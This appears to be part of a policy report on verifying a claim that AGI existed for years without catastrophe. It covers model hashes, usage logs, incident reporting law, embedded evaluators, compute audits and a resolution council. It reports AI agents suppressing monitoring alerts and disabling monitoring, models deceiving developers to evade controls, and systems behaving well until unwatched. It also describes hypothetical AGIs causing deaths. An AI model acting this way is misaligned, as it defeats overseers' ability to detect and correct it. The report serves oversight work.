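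A safety case can be wrong too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a mathematical proof applies to a description of a system, which the real system or its surroundings may not match. Following good practice doesn't guarantee a good result either. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the widely used safety standard IEC 61508 recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability by statistical testing. The difficulty is more basic for the strongest AI systems, because in Bengio's view nobody has a method that can demonstrably control even current general-purpose systems.

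British nuclear regulators worked around the problem by not relying on near-perfect software. Under guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, an operator could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record, so a plant that required greater safety also needed separate protection. The equivalent for AI would be to assume that a model will sometimes misbehave and to limit what it can reach when it does.

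Another approach is to release a system in stages, first where a failure would do little damage and more widely as the evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a formal version for self-driving cars, in which the length of the safe record determines how much future driving the assessor is willing to make predictions about. With staged release, years without catastrophe are useful evidence when a faulty system is likely to fail early and on a small scale. The approach would fail with a system that deliberately behaves well until the last stage.

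## The records and judges needed to check the claim

Anyone can look up when a bridge opened, but the equivalent facts about an AI system are mostly in its developer's private files. Few rules require the developer to keep those files or show them to outsiders.

| What the claimant must prove | Record that would prove it | Who holds it now | Who could inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system met the standard on a certain date | A dated copy of the model and harness, with test questions and answers | The developer, or anyone if the model's files are public | Testers the developer admits; sometimes the European Commission |
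| It then existed for N years with a real opportunity to do harm | Counts of copies, hours and permissions | The developer, cloud companies and business customers | Courts, and some evaluators in part |
| No catastrophe occurred | Incident reports, and evidence linking deaths or damage to AI | Developers, victims, hospitals, insurers and governments | Regulators, courts and, for public records, anyone |

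### Old models, usage logs and incident files

Testing an old system against a new standard requires running it again with the model file, the harness and the original settings. OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3 models, so outsiders can't retest Sloan's candidate for the first AGI unless OpenAI still has a copy and agrees to let them. Models with public files are easier to retest. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as having no company involvement. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the files of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which makes later retests possible but doesn't give outsiders the right to run them.

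A company could also alter the dates in its own files. It can remove that doubt by publishing, on the day training ends, a cryptographic hash, which is a short string of characters computed from the model file. Changing a single number in the file would change the hash. Years later, a judge can recompute the hash from the file and confirm that this exact model existed when the company published it. The hash does not show when anyone first used the model. A company that published hashes for 500 models could also later reveal whichever model suited it, so the judge should ask to see all 500.

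A monthly table would be enough to measure exposure if it gave the number of copies, the hours they ran, and how many of those hours included internet access or authority to spend money. Nobody would need to read anyone's conversations. A cloud company could confirm the computing time, and business customers could confirm the permissions. But the systems must not be able to edit the table. In October OpenAI reported finding that agents running inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to California's complaint as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Usage logs therefore belong on a separate computer that the agents cannot write to.

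The public would know about a disaster that killed thousands of people, though perhaps not about AI's part in it. For smaller events, outsiders depend heavily on what companies report. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that California's figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI counts cases the company itself reported, not separately confirmed attacks. The state says the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown, so even an attorney general with subpoena power does not claim to have a full list. OpenAI replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem; if so, the others should have their own lists.

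### What the law reaches

The European Commission has the broadest power to inspect models. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission can't tell from a developer's documents whether the developer has complied, or wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model and its source code.

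The Act has no category called AGI, so the Commission's compliance evaluation could supply test results but not decide whether a model is AGI. The Act also mainly covers models on the European market. Its preamble excludes a developer's own model if it is used purely for internal processes, isn't essential to a product for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. A secret research model could meet all three conditions.

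Developers of models with systemic risk must also record serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These reports go to the authorities, who don't have to publish them.

California's SB 53 is the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have to qualify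 under another part of the definition, such as the part covering models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls.

SB 53 covers some internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use themselves. If they remove confidential material from a document they publish under the law, they must keep the full version for five years. But the public can't obtain the incident reports, and the state's annual summaries, which start in 2027, will be anonymous. A checker might learn from them how many incidents occurred, but not which systems were involved.

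Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, but only from 2028. An auditor who starts then can examine what happened in 2026 only if the developer has kept the evidence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could watch training, question staff and examine how the company uses its models. Such access would help establish a start date. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, although some of the worst dangers may arise much earlier, during internal use.

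OpenAI has so far granted narrower access. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges the same about its own agreement. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but it can publish which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

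The other pilots have different limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which METR will first examine a single training run, OpenAI's largest to use reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Apollo Research is to investigate, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use. Apollo's investigation comes closest to the incident record needed to check the claim, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. None of the four is meant to decide whether a model is AGI or to count its copy-hours.

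Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has said that embedded evaluators should not have this kind of commercial tie. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before control what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms.

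The White House accord of September 2026 adds a broader promise by six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor can't use it to compel a company to provide access.

Even with full access, the records would be hard to check because there are so many of them. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had far worse judgement than human researchers. An inspector checking five years of logs would have to do the same on a much larger scale.

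### Finding a hidden system

A hidden system is the hardest case because outsiders would see nothing whether or not a company had a secret AGI. If one came to light later, it could move the start date back by years. It could also have caused incidents that are missing from everyone's count.

Companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, as noted in a comment Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the nearest thing to an inspection of these models. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, whether or not they planned to release them, and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR presumably had to trust each company to identify its most capable model. A company that wanted to hide an AGI could have offered its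 second-best model or declined to take part.

Computing records offer a check that depends less on the developer's honesty. An inspector could compare the chips a company owns or rents, and the electricity they use, with the training runs it has declared. A modern AI chip might complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would then take:

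> 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

That is 29 days on 100,000 chips. If the company has only those chips, the run takes up 8 per cent of its capacity for the year, and an inspector should notice the gap. If it has a million, the run takes up 0.8 per cent, which an inspector could easily miss among failed experiments and idle machines.

These records can rule out a large training run where there were too few chips for it, and they can give approximate dates for a run that did happen, but they can't show what the resulting model could do. Companies often use the same kinds of chips to train models and to serve customers, so a developer could record a secret training run as ordinary customer use. And if a new harness is enough to raise an existing model's score above the pass mark, AGI could be created without a large training run.

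Employees may be more likely than electricity meters to reveal a secret AGI. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. But that protection would not cover reporting a secret AGI that seemed safe and involved no such violation.

### Who should decide

Each possible judge has some interest in the answer.

| Judge | Interest in the answer | Evidence available |
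|---|---|---|
| Developer | Gains prestige and investors if AGI exists, and avoids liability if no catastrophe occurred | All its own files |
| Contract panel | Depends on the parties for appointment, and its verdict can move money between them | What the contract lets it see |
| Regulator | May want to show that its oversight worked, or that it needs more power | What the law lets it demand |
| Forecasting platform | Wants questions to close on time and users to accept the result | Mostly public sources |
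| Resolution council | Members may have past predictions or paid work to protect | What both sides agreed to hand over |

The developer knows the most about its system but also has the largest stake in the verdict. Reuters notes that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock market flotations. Even when an outsider runs the tests, the developer may control whether the results are published. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. A panel set up by contract, like the one OpenAI and Microsoft created, would be more independent, but it would rule only on whether a system meets that contract's definition of AGI.

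A regulator can demand evidence that other outsiders have to request, and it answers to the public. Aguilera Briones wants public institutions to have what he calls "definitional sovereignty", the capacity to challenge, certify and revise a definition they have adopted from others. California's attorney general has started to acquire the necessary expertise and plans to hire an AI expert and investigative technologists. But he is now suing OpenAI, so the company could reasonably object that he is not a neutral judge of its record.

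Forecasting platforms publish their rules and have little stake in the companies, but they can't make anyone produce a log. When a question can't be answered, they annul it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8 per cent. The researchers also had an expert check 100 questions written by their own AI system. Three needed annulment, all because the data source was unavailable. A question that depends on private usage logs would be much more likely to be annulled.

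A resolution council is a standing group of experts, agreed in advance, who rule on questions that written criteria alone can't settle. Forecasters have proposed one for AI because it could consider what a test would have shown if someone had run it. It could also publish its rulings so that later parties know how it interprets a disputed phrase.

The market for credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, already uses such groups. Its committees vote on whether a default or similar event has occurred. ForkLog reports complaints that these committees are opaque, have possible conflicts of interest and reach inconsistent results. So an AGI council should exclude anyone with money at stake and explain its decisions.

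Another proposal, described by a16z crypto, part of Marc Andreessen's investment firm, is to have a language model decide the outcome. The contract would fix the exact model and its instructions before anyone places a bet, so the parties couldn't choose a friendlier judge later. But Bosse and colleagues' three agents, based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, would not have annulled any of 1,499 questions, because the model tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed them as evidence. A model that did this when judging the contract could conclude that a year had no incidents just because an incident report was missing.

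### One complete version of the claim

A resolution council seems the best choice for judging a claim about several companies over several years, provided the developers agree in advance to give it their records. The terms below apply to the claim "AGI existed for five years without catastrophe, from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031".

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Standard | An AGI is a model with its harness that scores at or above the median of 1,000 representative adults in each of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties. It must also complete at least half of a private set of AI research projects that each take an experienced researcher a month. It must pass twice, on different questions. |
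| Start date | A system's time starts on the first day anyone uses it for work other than testing. Its developer must have published a hash of the model by then. A successor continues the count if it meets the standard and starts work within 30 days of the old system's retirement. |
| Exposure | In every year, qualifying systems must run for at least 1,000 copy-years with internet access and authority to spend money without asking each time. |
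| Catastrophe threshold | A single incident during the period that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The chance that it would not have happened without AGI must be above 50 per cent. |
| Judge | Before 2027 both sides approve a list of 30 people with no job, shares or paid work at an AI developer since 2024. A lottery picks nine, and five votes decide. If a developer fails to produce a record that these terms require, the council rules "undecided". |
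| Deadline | The council accepts evidence until 31 December 2033 and rules by 30 June 2034. The ruling is final for payments, but the council must publish a correction if it later proves wrong. |

The standard includes the research projects because Bengio and Christiano expect serious danger from systems that can do such work. The threshold for catastrophe is close to California's, but someone testing warnings of mass death could instead use the death of a tenth of humanity.

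Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for safety, in which a developer states its claims and outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them in public. The same evaluators could check the hashes and usage counts every year, so the council would not have to reconstruct them in 2033.

### Four test cases

In one hypothetical case, a developer starts using a qualifying system on 1 January 2027 but reveals it only in January 2029. It published a hash in time and has complete logs, which show that 40 copies did AI research in each of the secret years. No other company has a qualifying system before 2029. The secret years don't count, because 40 copy-years a year is far below the required 1,000. That leaves at most three years that do count, so the council rules the claim false. The exposure rule is the weak point in this ruling, because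 40 copies doing AI research with access to an AI company's own computers may have had more opportunity to do serious harm than a thousand copies running shops. And if the developer had never revealed the system, the council could not have considered it.

A developer might retire a qualifying model after 18 months, replace it the next day with another that qualifies, and do so again every 18 months. If the exposure is sufficient and no catastrophe occurs, the claim is true, because the terms count a line of successors. But none of the four models in the line served for longer than 18 months, so the verdict provides little evidence about a system that would wait three years before acting. The claim would be false if one successor started work 31 days after its predecessor retired and no other system qualified in the meantime.

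In one hypothetical case, an AGI reschedules maintenance at a chemical plant, and a gas leak kills 60 people. The developer blames an old valve that might have failed anyway. The council estimates that the chance of the leak was 30 per cent with the new schedule and would have been 12 per cent with the old one. The chance that the AGI was necessary for the leak is then (30 − 12) ÷ 30, or 60 per cent, so the claim is false. The 12 per cent is the least reliable figure because it depends on engineers' opinions about a valve that no longer exists. If they had said 15, the result would be exactly 50 per cent, which is not enough to refute the claim. The case would also fail to refute it if doctors found that ten of the victims had died of something else, because 50 deaths are not "more than 50".

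**A disaster discovered after the deadline.** Suppose the council rules the claim true in June 2034. A year later, investigators discover that an AGI changed a dosing table in hospital software in 2030, and that 200 patients died before a routine update replaced the table in 2031. The payments stand, and the council publishes a correction saying that the claim was false. Keeping the payments final protects the parties from endless litigation, but a developer that found the error in its logs in 2033 could win by keeping quiet for a few months. The parties could agree that deliberate concealment reverses the payment, although somebody would still have to prove what the developer knew, probably from the developer's own files.
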